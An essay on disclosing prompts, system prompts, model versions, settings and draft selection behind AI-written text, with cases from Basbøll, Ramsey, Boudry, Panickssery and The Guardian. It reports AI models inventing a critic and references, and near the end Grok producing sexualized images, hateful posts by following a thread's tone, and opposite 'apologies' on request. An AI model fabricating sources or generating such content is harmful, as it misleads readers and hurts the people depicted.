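# Disclosing the prompt, model and settings behind AI-generated text

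## What goes into an AI-written text and what could be disclosed

A large language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly computing which words are likely to come next and adding one. People now use such models to write essays, speeches, reports and forum posts, and many publish the results under their own names. Readers normally see only the finished text, not what the writer asked for, which model produced the answer, how many attempts the writer discarded or how much the writer changed afterwards. Some readers want this information, and often ask writers to "just post the prompt", but people disagree about whether writers are obliged to share it.

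A prompt is everything the writer gives the model as instruction or material for a text. *The Prompt as Practice* (2026), an essay on the history of the word, traces it back to the command line, where a prompt signals that a computer is ready for input, and before that to the classroom, where it is the assignment a teacher sets. Few published texts come from one instruction followed by one answer, though the newest sense of the word still suggests this.

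### From request to publication

"The Significance of Sleep" is a five-paragraph essay about the sleep researcher Matthew Walker. Thomas Basbøll, who writes about academic writing, made it with GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020. In *Are Language Models Deprived of Electric Sleep?*, he publicly described nearly the whole process. He began by giving the model a title and one sentence: "Matthew Walker is a prominent sleep researcher." GPT-3 continued from there.

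A language model writes text one token at a time, and each token is a word or a fragment of a word. In a 2020 guide to GPT-3, the essayist Gwern explained that the model assigns a probability to each of about 51,000 possible tokens, given all the text so far. Software then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model calculates the probabilities again. Choosing each token at random according to those probabilities is called sampling.

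Settings are the adjustable controls on this process, and Basbøll listed his. Temperature, which makes sampling more or less random, was 0.77; at zero the software always takes the most likely token. "Top P" was 0.9, which restricted the choice to the most likely tokens that together held 90 percent of the probability. Two penalties of 0.95 discouraged repetition, and each continuation could run to 208 tokens. "Best of" was 18, which, as Gwern described it, means that the system writes eighteen continuations independently and returns the one with the highest total likelihood. Basbøll therefore never saw the other seventeen drafts at each step. Gwern had also found that this feature made GPT-3 more likely to fall into loops, at least in poetry, which may be one reason Basbøll's essay began repeating itself at the third step.

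Basbøll then redrafted the essay several times. GPT-3 had added headings, so he removed them, gathered the remaining sentences into a paragraph, added a sentence saying that scholars had recently criticized Walker's work, and resubmitted the whole text. The model supplied a critic, Rosalind Doris, and a 2018 paper of hers in *Science*. Basbøll concluded that she and most of the reference list were probably made up. In later steps he deleted repetitions, merged two paragraphs and needed several attempts to get a plausible list of references. Each submission contained the essay so far, so the later prompts consisted mostly of GPT-3's earlier output, lightly edited. The essay therefore has several prompts, and a request to disclose "the prompt" would have to specify which one.

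Many writers also choose among drafts themselves. *AI Fan Fiction* (2020) describes a script that offered twelve continuations at each step of a story; the author picked one or asked for twelve more. Gwern estimated he kept about one GPT-3 poem in every three to five, compared with one in 50 to 100 from the previous model. For an opinion piece by GPT-3 published in September 2020, staff at *The Guardian* ran the same instructions and opening sentences eight times. According to an account from RMIT University in Melbourne, the editors then combined passages from the eight results, cut lines and paragraphs, and rearranged some of them. The prompt for that piece is short enough to print easily, but a good part of what readers saw came from the editors' selections and cuts.

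Basbøll could show GPT-3's entire input because it consisted only of what he submitted. If a writer requested the sleep essay through a chat application in late 2026, the input would also include a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the writer's prompt, usually by the company that runs the application. These instructions directly affect the prose. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, found that the system prompt for Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.1 includes instructions to give brief, concise responses and to avoid the words "genuinely" and "honestly". A reader who saw only the writer's prompt might well credit the writer for the concise style and word choice.

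The writer often cannot disclose this layer even when willing. Anthropic publishes more of it than it has to, but its *System prompts* page covers only one version of the core text, for some chats with web search turned off. The company does not publish the versions it uses in other chats. In April 2026, Willison noticed that the descriptions of the model's tools were missing as well. In September he asked Fable 5.1 about a rule he could not find on the page, and the model described further blocks of instructions on memory, search and file creation. A model's description of its own instructions is weak evidence by itself, but this one is consistent with what Anthropic acknowledges.

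The model may also be given material to work from. In *Show Us the Prompts*, the philosopher Boudry describes having Claude write a rebuttal to a critic. Along with the prompt, he supplied samples of his style, his standard arguments, earlier articles and his recent posts on X. If the model searches the web, the pages it opens become part of its input, and the writer may never look at them. Some applications also load stored instruction files. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI strongly recommends that developers audit such files because GPT-6 Astra is sensitive to instructions in them. The same model can hand parts of a job to subagents, which are further runs of a model working in parallel, and the messages between them are prompts that no human wrote.

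The model and settings also need more care than they seem to. A model version is the exact release that produced a text, not the name of the product. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists an alias, "chat-latest", for the newest model in the paid versions of ChatGPT, and OpenAI changed the model behind it on October 7 and again on November 24. "Written with ChatGPT, November 2026" therefore fits more than one model. An identifier such as "claude-opus-5" is more useful because Anthropic's *Migration guide* describes it as fixed.

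With some recent models, writers can no longer choose several of the numerical settings in Basbøll's list. Claude Opus 4.7, its successors and GPT-6 Astra reject any temperature or top P other than the default. The main setting left is the reasoning effort level, which controls how much the model works through a problem before and while it answers. The default level also differs between versions. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, a request that doesn't specify effort ran at "high" on Claude Opus 5 and runs at "medium" on its successor, so disclosing "default settings" is meaningful only alongside an exact model version.

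### Label, account of use and generation record

A writer at the end of this chain could disclose a little or a lot. A label is only a statement that AI wrote or helped write the text. An account of use describes, in the writer's own words, what the model did and what the writer did. A generation record is the material itself: the prompt, system prompt, model version, settings, sources consulted and human edits. For the sleep essay, the three might read as follows.

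| Disclosure | For "The Significance of Sleep" |
|---|---|
| Label | "Written with the help of AI." |
| Account of use | "I wrote the title and a few key sentences. GPT-3 wrote the rest, including the references, most of which are fictional. I tidied the paragraphs and cut repetitions." |
| Generation record | "text-davinci-002; temperature 0.77; top P 0.9; penalties 0.95; maximum length 208; best of 18", followed by each submission, output and edit, with the human sentences in bold. |

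Basbøll published something close to the bottom row, but it lacks the seventeen unseen drafts per step and some of his failed attempts at the reference list.

The label "AI wrote this" can apply to texts produced in very different ways. Boudry has published two AI-written replies to opponents, both openly marked. One is the rebuttal with the extensive prompt, which took two or three rounds of prompting and in which he did not change a word. The other took him less than a minute, and he posted it without reading it. A label can also conflict with the fuller account printed next to it. *The Guardian* ran its GPT-3 piece under a headline that credited a robot with the entire article, while an editor's note below the text gave the instructions and described the human help. The Next Web's *The Guardian’s GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020) objected to this discrepancy.

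Some accounts of AI use establish more than others. Boudry told his readers what went into his long prompt but did not print it, so they have to take his word for it. In *Reagle's Espanso AI Prompts*, the scholar Reagle gives his editing prompts word for word and explains how he keeps the model's sentences out of his own. He confines AI feedback to comments, marks it there as quotation, and reviews every change to the file. This is information about provenance, meaning which person or model produced which part of a text, and how. Basbøll's bold type gives the same kind of information for the sleep essay.

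Most of a generation record can come from a transcript, which is the full exchange between writer and model, including drafts, tool use and corrections. Willison published the exported transcript of an entire programming session along with his article on system prompts. The discussion forum LessWrong's policy on AI writing lets members post such transcripts in a labelled, collapsible section, provided the post makes sense without it. A transcript still leaves out the system prompt and any changes the writer made after copying the text into another program.

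Readers can get some idea of whether AI wrote a text without the writer's help by using a detector, which is software that estimates the likelihood from the text alone. Boudry ran one, Pangram, on a widely shared article about the Islamization of France and got a result of 99 percent. That result amounts to an AI label with a probability attached. A detector score can't reveal the prompt, so Boudry was left wondering whether the author had asked for a "catastrophist obituary" in a single line or supplied a long set of notes for the model to arrange.

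### What readers would use them for

Some readers want disclosure to help them decide whether to read a text at all. In *midtermist12's quick takes*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter wrote that a long, structured text used to be a sign that its writer knew the topic and had put in some work. When prose has the familiar AI style, the commenter argued, a reader can't tell careful thought from a ten-word prompt, so extra scrutiny is rational. A label would tell this reader little, since the AI style is already visible, but an account of the work behind the text would help. *Don't let LLMs write for you* accepts that a half-generated text might contain a carefully thought-out idea, but concludes that looking for it isn't worth the trouble. A reader who follows that rule needs only the label to decide.

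Readers need more than a label to judge the content. In the sleep essay, the bold type shows that Basbøll supplied the claim that scholars had criticized Walker, and that GPT-3 added Rosalind Doris and her paper without a source in the prompt. A reader with this record knows to check the sentence about Doris first. With only the label, the reader would have equal reason to doubt every sentence, including the correct reference to Walker's book.

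Other readers want to generate the text again. Some want the same words, to test the writer's claim about where they came from. They need at least the model version and the settings, and even then sampling may produce different words. Others want a different text from the same request. Panickssery's *Just Posting Some Prompts* quotes the newsletter writer Byrne Hobart, who wants the prompt so that ChatGPT can write the essay "in the context of my interests". He doesn't need the temperature setting or the original model for this.

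### How the demand arose

The first people to print their prompts were mostly experimenters, whose readers wanted to know what the machine could do. Gwern's 2020 collection of GPT-3 poems and parodies came with advice on prompts and settings, partly because bad prompts or settings had caused so many of the model's reported failures. A commenter on *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* asked for a "share" button that would save all the settings and the rejected responses. The commenter argued that highlights give too good an impression of the model, even to readers who know they are highlights. Basbøll published his record because the statistician Andrew Gelman suggested that he give the inputs and outputs in full, so that readers could tell his contribution from GPT-3's.

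By 2025 the models wrote fluently enough for everyday use, and the request for prompts became a complaint about the people using them. In *I'd rather read the prompt*, Ramsey was annoyed by students who pasted in answers from a chatbot. Similar remarks spread through newsletters and social media over the following year, and Boudry asked writers whose work detectors had flagged why they didn't show their prompts if they saw nothing wrong in what they had done. Hardly anyone seems to have done so. Panickssery had read many such complaints but had never seen a writer respond by posting prompts, so he posted some of his own, for eleven research reports. He could recover what he had typed for only five of them. For the other six, he had a specification that Claude had written from his prompt.

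Some readers mainly want vouching, which means that a named person takes responsibility for each claim and is ready to answer questions about it, whatever tools that person used. On whether writers should publish the prompt, people hold three main views. The first is that writers should publish the prompt instead of the generated text. The second is that they may publish the text if they include the prompt with it. The third is that writers owe readers nothing beyond the text.

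## The view that the prompt should be published instead of the text

In early May 2025, bloggers shared *I'd rather read the prompt*, an essay whose title sums up this view. Its author, Ramsey, is a computer scientist who grades students' assignments. To show what he receives, he wrote a sample answer himself, on the drawbacks of Euler angles, which describe an object's rotation with three numbers. The sample starts by repeating the question, lists three drawbacks under bold headings, and ends by repeating that there are drawbacks. Two of the three largely concern the same flaw. Ramsey writes that he can recognize ChatGPT's style in such answers, but not clearly enough to make it worth reporting a student.

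### Ramsey's case and his test

Ramsey bases his argument on why people write, and expressly sets aside honesty and fairness as reasons. He thinks people write to communicate their own thoughts, which needn't be profound and can be about a vacation or a dog. He holds that a model has no original thoughts, so any thought in the text must have come from the writer's prompt, and the model adds only length. He considers generated text worse than plagiarism, because a plagiarist at least passes on a human's thoughts.

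The argument applies even if a model has a new idea, because the idea still isn't the writer's, and someone who wants to know what the writer thinks can ignore it. The blogger Hidde similarly argues in *The human input is more interesting* that the point of a lot of art is that a human wanted or decided something, and that the resulting object matters less. But a reader who will take good ideas from anywhere has much less reason to skip the output.

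In the classroom, the student may well have pasted Ramsey's own question into ChatGPT as the prompt. Ramsey would learn nothing about Euler angles from reading it, but he would see that the student had contributed nothing, which is useful for grading.

Ramsey also tried the comparison on his own essay. He gave Google's model Gemini his 111-word thesis paragraph and a 21-word instruction to complete the essay in two short paragraphs. Gemini returned 234 words, compared with 132 in the whole prompt. Ramsey found the result boring and called it a lengthy rehash. In one 22-word sentence, Gemini suggested that people want efficiency and then explained what that means. Ramsey cut the sentence to eight words, and then to six: "Perhaps people do it for efficiency."

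"Rehash" is a little unfair. In the thesis paragraph, Ramsey promises guesses about why people write with models but doesn't give any. Gemini supplied several: people want to save effort, have deadlines, or doubt that their own writing is good enough. The last is close to a reason he gives later in the essay, that some of his peers think a model writes better than they do. But his version contains things Gemini couldn't have known. He has seen this belief more often among people writing in a second language, and often among first-time programmers. He also suspects that researchers hand their peer reviews to a model for the same reason students hand over their homework, because they see the task as a hurdle. Gemini's paragraphs look much thinner next to his essay than next to the prompt, and I think that is the better evidence for his view.

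The test is limited evidence about prompts in general. Most of the prompt was finished prose that he had written for readers, so it would be expected to read better than the continuation. The 21 words of instruction would not be worth reading by themselves. He also gave Gemini only a thesis to work from, and he ran the test once.

Ramsey also claims that the output has "less substance than the prompt". This can only be true if the model leaves out some of the prompt's ideas or introduces errors, since a text that is merely padded still contains those ideas. He reports that when his peers use models to fix the tone of professional messages, the model obscures the meaning and often makes up important details.

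A discussion on LessWrong, *What if I, literally, just show you the prompt?*, includes an example of a model adding something false. Gemini had helped to write an essay about "egregores", roughly, groups or institutions that people regard as having a life of their own. To describe how a monopoly absorbs small groups, it borrowed the Lotka–Volterra equations, which biologists use for predators and prey:

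dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = δxy − γy

Here x is the quantity of prey (the small groups), y is the quantity of predator (the monopoly), and β is the rate at which the monopoly captures groups. Gemini wrote that if nobody restrains β, the monopoly will inevitably strip the whole ecosystem. A commenter pointed out that nearly all solutions of these equations are cycles, in which the prey always recovers. The average quantity of prey over a cycle is γ/δ, which doesn't depend on β. The equations make the essay look more rigorous but contradict the claim they are meant to support, so readers would have lost nothing if they had seen the writer's request instead of the equations.

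### Falkovich's and Hobart's versions

The writer Jacob Falkovich, whom Panickssery quotes, thinks models write well enough if the writer tells them exactly what to say, to whom and how, including the structure of the argument and the writer's personal connection to it. But by then the writer has already explained everything to Claude, and Falkovich asks why only Claude should get the explanation. Text generated from a thin prompt has little of the writer in it, but his argument covers the long, careful prompts that Ramsey's test leaves out, because readers can read those prompts directly.

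A full prompt can still be hard to read. A reader who wanted Boudry's answer to his critic would have to assemble it from the earlier writing he gave Claude. Other writers dictate a rambling note and ask the model to shorten it, so the complaint about length applies to the prompt instead. Some readers would prefer the ramble anyway because it sounds like a person, but they would give up some clarity.

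Byrne Hobart wants the prompt for almost the opposite reason from Ramsey, because Hobart expects to read generated prose, but tailored to him. The idea seems to appeal to other newsletter writers. According to Panickssery, David Chapman shared Hobart's remark, and Paul Millerd hoped the practice would become native to online writing, with easy embeds.

Hobart's approach works best when the prompt is a general request that depends little on the writer's private files. Its main drawback is that readers no longer share a text. A reader who finds a false citation in a published essay can warn the others, but if each reader generates their own version, which the prompt's writer has never seen, a correction to one may not apply to any other.

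### The information argument

The idea that a model only adds length can be made precise. Let M be what is in the writer's mind, P the prompt, R the random choices made in sampling, and T the text. Suppose that the model consults no outside sources, that the writer publishes whatever comes out, and that the reader has the same model with the same settings. The model is then a fixed procedure f, and

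T = f(P, R).

The software makes its random choices without any access to the writer's mind, so M can affect T only through P. Information theory has a measure for this. The mutual information I(A; B) is the amount by which learning A reduces uncertainty about B, and here

I(M; T | P) = 0, which implies I(M; T) ≤ I(M; P).

The equation means that a reader who has the prompt learns nothing more about the writer's mind from the text. The inequality, an instance of the data-processing inequality from information theory, means that a reader can never learn more about the writer from the text alone than from the prompt alone, and may learn less. If "substance" means information about the writer, Ramsey's claim is nearly right, because the output has at most as much of it as the prompt.

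The text contains the results of random choices made during generation, which the prompt lacks, but a reader can learn nothing about the writer from them. At temperature zero there are no random choices, so a reader with the model could in principle compute the whole text from the prompt.

The result no longer holds once the writer chooses between drafts. The fan-fiction writer who picked one of twelve continuations at each step could reveal up to log₂ 12, or about 3.6, bits of information about his preferences each time. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a writer gives the model three ideas, gets twenty back and keeps ten, there are 184,756 possible selections, so the choice can carry up to about 17.5 bits about the writer's judgment, none of which is in the prompt. Basbøll's "best of 18" setting adds no such information,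 because software made that selection by likelihood. Edits by hand also carry information about the writer. A reader who wants to know the writer's mind should ask for the choices and edits as well as the prompt.

The mathematics also leaves out the work of computing the text. The product of two ten-digit numbers follows from the rules of arithmetic, so by this measure the answer adds nothing to the question, but people still use calculators to find it. Readers don't have a model's knowledge, and they can have access to a model without knowing what it would write. And the argument covers only information about the writer, while many readers open an article to learn about its subject.

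### What Panickssery's prompts contain

Panickssery posted one prompt that shows this gap well. It is exactly 100 words long, not counting the command that starts the project. He asks for a report on why people dislike paying for things "continuously", such as by the minute for Netflix or by the second for a waiting Uber. (His sentence omits the verb "like", but the meaning is clear.) He gives gym memberships and taxi meters as further examples and lists two terms to look into, "flat-rate bias" and "taxi-meter effect". Then he asks for a taxonomy, all the theories with the evidence for and against each, and the implications for individuals and businesses.

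By his description, the report covers 15 real-world domains and five families of theory, none of which the prompt sets out. In one family, choosing a flat rate can be rational because it keeps open the option of using more. In another, customers have mistaken beliefs, for instance about how much they will use. The others involve the pain of paying, loss aversion and self-control. *The Red and the Black*, an article on mental accounting, describes an immediate pain of paying that can undermine the pleasure of a purchase, as when a ticking taxi meter makes the ride less enjoyable. The prompt includes the phrase "taxi-meter effect" but doesn't explain it.

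A reader can learn from this prompt that Panickssery is curious about the subject, has noticed some examples and knows two terms. That is probably most of what he contributed, so Ramsey would be right that the writer's thought is in the prompt. But the prompt is a poor substitute for the report if the reader wants to understand pricing. It would suit Hobart well, since a restaurant owner could add a line about set menus and run it again.

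The social media report is closer to what Falkovich has in mind. Its specification, about 135 words long, gives the thesis that social media has moved political power from gatekeepers to ordinary citizens. It also gives the main objection, that social media has been bad for democracy, and a reply, that the critics confuse democracy with outcomes they favor and that the populist revolts they complain about are themselves mass participation. A reader could argue with this without reading the report. However, Claude wrote the specification because Panickssery had lost his original prompt, so the reader would still be reading generated text.

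Another specification, for "The Prisoner's Dilemma is Good", has less detail, at only 75 words. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by betraying the other, though both would be better off if neither did. The specification states that such betrayal is often good for society and gives the examples of companies that undercut a cartel and criminals who inform on each other. It tells the model to address counterarguments but doesn't name any, so a skeptical reader who had only the specification would get the claim without a defense of it.

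Evidence matters even more in the report on adult illiteracy in the United States. Panickssery argues that the commonly quoted figures are misleading because the tests behind them also measure inference and the ability to navigate a document. The report includes actual test questions and the share of people who answered each correctly, so that readers can judge for themselves. In the specification, he asks for those questions and figures but doesn't supply them. If he published it alone, readers would have his opinion without the evidence they need to dispute it.

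Some of the material in a generated text may come from neither the prompt nor the model. For another report, Panickssery asked for as much data as possible on how widely ages at death have varied, for each year of American history and for other countries, with a write-up of every source. If a model searches the web for this data, the text depends on the search results as well as the prompt and the random choices. Having the same model then doesn't help readers much unless they repeat the search and find the same pages.

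One of his prompts contains a good deal of thinking as well as requests. It begins with a division he sees between people who would let conscious AI systems inherit the future and people who put humans first. He splits the first position into a "hard" version, which would replace humans, and a "soft" version, which would only give AI systems rights. He argues that the soft version would also end with humans being replaced, because the AI systems would be more numerous and productive. He then asks for a timeline, profiles of the people involved and a survey of established figures' views. The opening would make a short post by itself, but the requests are of little use to a reader without the results.

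Panickssery posted prompts, but an automated filter for AI writing still rejected the LessWrong copy of his post. The rejection notice rules out work that a language model generated, co-wrote or edited. The specifications written by Claude may have triggered the filter.

### Running prompts, reading conversations and writing for people

Running a prompt can take far longer than reading the result. *Alien Interiority*, by michaeldeank, presents an essay of 1,326 words that AI generated entirely, through a "harness", a program that takes a model through a series of steps. One run took 45 minutes and used 300,000 tokens. If a thousand readers each ran it, they would use 750 hours of machine time to get something that takes about six minutes to read. The harness took michaeldeank only 15 minutes to design, so Ramsey could fairly object that there was little human thought to recover from it. But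 michaeldeank declined to explain the process at all, to avoid spreading methods of having AI write for people. That concern also applies to publishing prompts in order to discourage generated writing, since a good prompt helps people produce more of it.

In a long conversation there may be no single prompt to publish, and the exchange can be much harder to read than the resulting text. Willison (2024) quoted the writer Cal Newport, who had used ChatGPT to work on an article. Newport called his dialogue "frustratingly meandering" and compared the process to excavating an essay. The dialogue gave him research ideas and mediocre paragraphs he might be able to use after enough editing, but he still had to look up facts and write sentences himself. A reader given the dialogue instead of the article would have to extract the essay again without knowing which ideas Newport had rejected.

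In *What if I, literally, just show you the prompt?*, LessWrong user CstineSublime considered posting prompts in place of polished writing, and asked whether readers would get more from instructions to a model or from a piece that addresses them directly. The reply was that direct prose works better because it is easier to understand. A model can carry out an instruction such as "address counterarguments", but a human reader needs the counterarguments themselves. CstineSublime had also noticed that writing a prompt often removes the need to ask the model anything, because by the end the writer has worked out what to say. The writer can then take out the instructions and publish the rest as an ordinary post.

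## The view that readers need the prompt beside the text to judge it

A writer can also publish both the prompt and the text. Someone who had Panickssery's report on pricing together with his 100-word request would get the theories and the evidence, and would also see how little of either came from him. People who want the prompt beside the text mostly want to know how far to trust the text. In *Show Us the Prompts* (August 2026), Boudry argues for this, starting from how people read any text.

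### Reading with charity

Boudry has no general objection to AI writing. He uses Claude to proofread his drafts, and he has enjoyed generated poems, stories and jokes, often more because he knew a model had written them. But when he discovers late that a model wrote an essay meant to persuade him, he resents it and immediately loses interest.

To explain why, he turns to the philosopher Paul Grice. People never state everything they mean, and even a careful academic paper leaves out context, premises and steps of reasoning. A speaker gives enough clues, and the listener works out the rest by assuming that the words are relevant, informative, coherent and mostly true. Listeners do this even with opponents. The philosophers Willard Van Orman Quine and Donald Davidson separately arrived at a more general rule, the principle of charity, under which a listener interprets an unclear remark in the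 way that makes most sense. If someone seems to have said something absurd, the listener has probably misunderstood.

When a sentence is vague, readers work to find a sensible meaning because they assume the writer had one. Boudry complains that AI prose exploits this habit, though perhaps nobody had a meaning in mind. Boudry thinks the problem is hard to spot because readers must slow down and read each sentence carefully before they realize that there is "nobody home".

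For *A small experiment in academic writing* (October 2026), the historian Poy asked Gemini Flash-Lite, a very cheap model, for 1,500 words on how historians have written about labor in Argentina before 1930. The resulting text attributed to "some analysts" the view that immigration had hindered solidarity among workers, and to "other studies" the opposite view. Poy, who knows the field well, found no references and no debate in which two positions actually addressed each other. He thought most of the sentences would work just as well with Chilean or Italian names. His whole prompt was one sentence giving the subject, the length and the format. A reader who saw it would know that Poy had not given the model any historians to cite, and would have good reason to doubt that "some analysts" refers to anyone, whereas a charitable reader without the prompt would assume that the writer had particular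 historians in mind and left out their names to save space.

Some theorists go further than Boudry. *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* describes the view that generated text is like marks a wave leaves on a beach, which happen to spell out lines of Wordsworth. The marks mean nothing by themselves, and readers supply all the sense. But generated text differs from the marks because a person asks for it. Panickssery wanted a report on a particular question and got one, so he meant at least something by it. How much a person meant by a generated text varies a great deal, and readers can estimate it from the prompt.

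A difficulty with the charity argument is that if charity makes reading possible, as Boudry believes, readers need it for generated text too, and it is sometimes justified. Poy produced another essay on the same subject with Claude Opus 5.5, which he told to spend fifteen minutes on research and to base the essay on sources. The model collected 22 PDFs and kept an "evidence ledger" with the exact passage and page number behind each claim. It also noted how much of each source it had read and which quotations it had not checked against the scanned page. A reader who assumed that a vague phrase in this essay had a definite source could look up that source.

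Both essays would carry the same label, so Boudry's argument is a stronger case for showing the prompt than against AI prose. Even the prompt, though, wouldn't show which sources Poy supplied. When the model listed works it couldn't get, he gave it the six or seven he had in a folder, and the essay may well lean towards those. He also changed both the model and the prompt, so his comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from better instructions.

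Boudry has only half met his own demand, since he never published the prompt for his AI-written rebuttal. Claude wrote even the first description of the prompt that readers saw. Boudry had asked for a dramatic reveal in the final paragraph, where Claude wrote, in his voice, that all he had done was supply an extensive prompt. This leaves out the later rounds of prompting. People told him that most readers didn't realize that an AI had written the piece until that paragraph, so they had given the rest of it the charity that he thinks such prose exploits.

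### What readers can learn from a prompt

The art theorist Boris Groys made a related point three years earlier in *From Writing to Prompting* (2023). He observes that a reader can't look into an author's brain to compare the original intention with the finished text, but can compare generated text with its prompt. Groys sees the output as the machine's interpretation of the prompt. Readers can compare the two only if the writer publishes the prompt, though Groys isn't campaigning for disclosure and considers the difference between human and machine texts irrelevant to readers.

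A prompt is itself a piece of writing, so it doesn't fully reveal the writer's intention. Someone who requests a one-sided essay might want to mislead the public or might be practicing for a debate. But writers have a practical reason to be franker in a prompt than in an essay, because a model can't act on a wish they keep private. A writer who wants the opposing case left out usually has to ask for that.

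Suppose a local newsletter prints this invented paragraph about a charge for driving into the town center:

> Towns that introduced a charge saw traffic fall within a year, and their shops lost little trade. Our council should adopt one.

Either of these prompts, also invented, could have produced it:

> Find out what happened in towns that introduced a driving charge, including any where it failed. Then write a short paragraph on whether our council should adopt one.

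> Write a short paragraph to persuade our council to adopt a driving charge. Use towns where it worked and leave out any where it failed.

The paragraph mentions no failures. This is some evidence that there were few if the model was given the neutral prompt, which told it to look for them, but not if it was given the one-sided prompt.

Some made-up numbers show the size of the difference. Say the reader starts out thinking it equally likely that the charge did or didn't fail badly somewhere. Say also that a model with the neutral prompt would miss or omit real failures 20 percent of the time. Then, by Bayes' rule,

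P(failures | none mentioned) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.17.

With the one-sided prompt, the model would mention no failures even if there were some, so the probability that there were failures stays at 0.5. A reader who can't see the prompt and thinks the two prompts equally likely would put it at about 0.38. That reader trusts the paragraph too little if it came from the neutral prompt and too much if it came from the one-sided prompt. A writer who had used the neutral prompt would therefore gain by publishing it.

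Readers need the prompt much less to judge what the paragraph says than to judge what it leaves out. Anyone can look up whether traffic fell, regardless of who wrote the sentence or why. This is part of why Tyler Cowen and Richard Hanania, whom Boudry argues against, attach so little importance to who wrote a text. But few readers will research a driving charge themselves. They rely on the writer to have looked for the bad cases, and they can't tell from the paragraph whether anyone did.

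Questions can slant a text as much as orders can. "Why did the charge ruin the shops?" assumes that the charge ruined them, and a model's answer will often explain a supposed fact without addressing whether it is true. If the writer then reports that AI found five reasons for the damage, readers may take those reasons as evidence that there was damage. In a long conversation, many small questions and agreeable answers can slant the text gradually, so readers may need the whole transcript to notice it.

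A persona can also mislead readers. If the writer asks for the piece in the voice of a shopkeeper who opposed the charge and then changed her mind, the model will invent her memories of empty streets and her change of heart. Readers treat such details as testimony until they see from the prompt that the shopkeeper is made up.

Instructions about style also affect readers' judgment. Poy told Claude to avoid the filler typical of AI writing. Many readers take stock phrases as a sign that nobody took trouble over a text, so they assume somebody did when the phrases are missing. Poy had edited nothing, and a reader with the prompt would know that Poy had asked for plainer prose.

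### Selection among drafts

A writer can publish an honest, neutral prompt and still mislead readers by running it many times. If a model produces a striking draft with probability p, the chance of getting at least one in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If one draft in ten is striking, a writer who generates eight and keeps the best will have a striking one 57 percent of the time (1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.57). A reader who sees only that draft might reasonably think the model usually writes this well. Even if only one draft in a hundred is striking, 69 attempts give the writer an even chance of getting one. Reading 69 drafts is tedious, but the writer can have another model sort them.

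Splicing passages from several drafts has a much larger effect. Suppose a piece has five passages, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of being striking. All five will be striking in one draft out of 100,000. If the writer has eight drafts, each passage has a 0.57 chance of being striking in at least one of them, so the chance of splicing together five striking passages is 0.57⁵, or about 6 percent. Real passages don't fit together so freely, but the model would almost never produce the spliced piece in one attempt.

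*The Guardian*'s editors spliced its GPT-3 article together from eight drafts. Their note included the instruction to write a short piece in simple language on why humans have nothing to fear from AI. It also included the opening they had supplied, in which the writer says it is an AI and wants to convince readers not to worry. Without the note, a reader might think that GPT-3 had chosen to reassure people, when the newspaper had chosen that conclusion and GPT-3 had supplied the arguments for it. The editors didn't print the drafts, so readers can't tell which sentences originally appeared together.

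The newspaper's opinion editor explained the decision to Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists. Publishing one draft would have been fine, she said, but readers would have missed what was in the others, and publishing all eight would have been too much. She wanted people to see the range of cheeky and earnest passages. She also described picking out the best arguments as normal editing, saying, "It's what we do with human writers." She considered the published version representative of GPT-3's best outputs.

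Her comparison with human writers works if readers only wanted an argument about AI. But given the headline, many must have read the article to find out how well a robot could write, and the selecting and cutting changed the answer. An unedited draft chosen at random, even a dull one, would have been better evidence.

### Quoted output as evidence about a model

The case for showing the prompt is strongest when someone quotes a model to show how models behave. The quotation is then evidence, and the prompt is part of the conditions that produced it. If a model writes that it is afraid of being switched off, readers will want to know whether the user had asked it to play a frightened computer or had asked for something unrelated, such as a spreadsheet formula.

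LessWrong wrote this view into its 2025 policy on AI writing, which let members quote model output below the forum's usual quality standard on three conditions. They had to label it as a quotation, with some information about which model produced it and how they had prompted it. The output had to be the subject of the discussion, so that human-written text couldn't easily replace it. The member's own part of the post had to be substantive. The policy didn't require the exact prompt or the settings, so a summary such as "I asked it to argue with me" might have been enough.

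For other posts with AI help, the same LessWrong policy asked for substantial human work and for the member to vouch for the result, but not for the prompt. One commenter worried that a person could comply by typing a vague request for an essay and proofreading the result, and wanted to know that the author had contributed more. LessWrong has since adopted a newer policy.

A similar rule would have helped reporters at the start of 2026. According to Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026), Reuters, Newsweek, CNBC and other outlets ran headlines that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had apologized for generating sexualized images of minors and was fixing its safeguards. Grok did write an apology that mentioned a review at xAI, but a user of the social network X had asked it to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". Most of the coverage left out the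 request. *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* also traces the statement to a user's request.

Another user asked for "a defiant non-apology", and Grok produced one that dismissed the images as "just pixels" and told critics to log off. The same model, responding to the same events, had followed two opposite requests. It would have written the apology whether or not anyone at xAI had regrets, so the apology was no evidence of the company's attitude. Techdirt found no sign that xAI had admitted a failure or was changing anything, though readers of the headlines could easily have believed that the company was dealing with the problem. That same week, the magazine *Wired* counted at least 90 images from Grok of women in swimsuits or partly undressed in under five minutes.

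The user's request was always public, in the same thread as the apology. Publishing the prompt beside a text therefore helps only while the two stay together, and anyone who quotes the text elsewhere can leave out the prompt.

When a text is used as evidence about a model, the user's prompt may not be enough either. In July 2025, after Grok had posted offensive material, its account posted an explanation, quoted by Willison (2025). One of the causes it listed was an instruction to "follow the tone and context" of the user, which had led Grok to go along with earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones. A reader who had seen only the user's question would have blamed the user or the model, without knowing that an instruction the user hadn't written was part of the cause.

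xAI published a revised system prompt afterwards. The Decoder quoted lines that encourage politically incorrect claims if the evidence for them is good, and that let Grok ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer. These lines help outsiders interpret Grok's political statements. As The Decoder pointed out, though, xAI disclosed little about the training data or about how it had shaped the model's behavior in training, so part of the explanation would be missing even with every prompt on the table.

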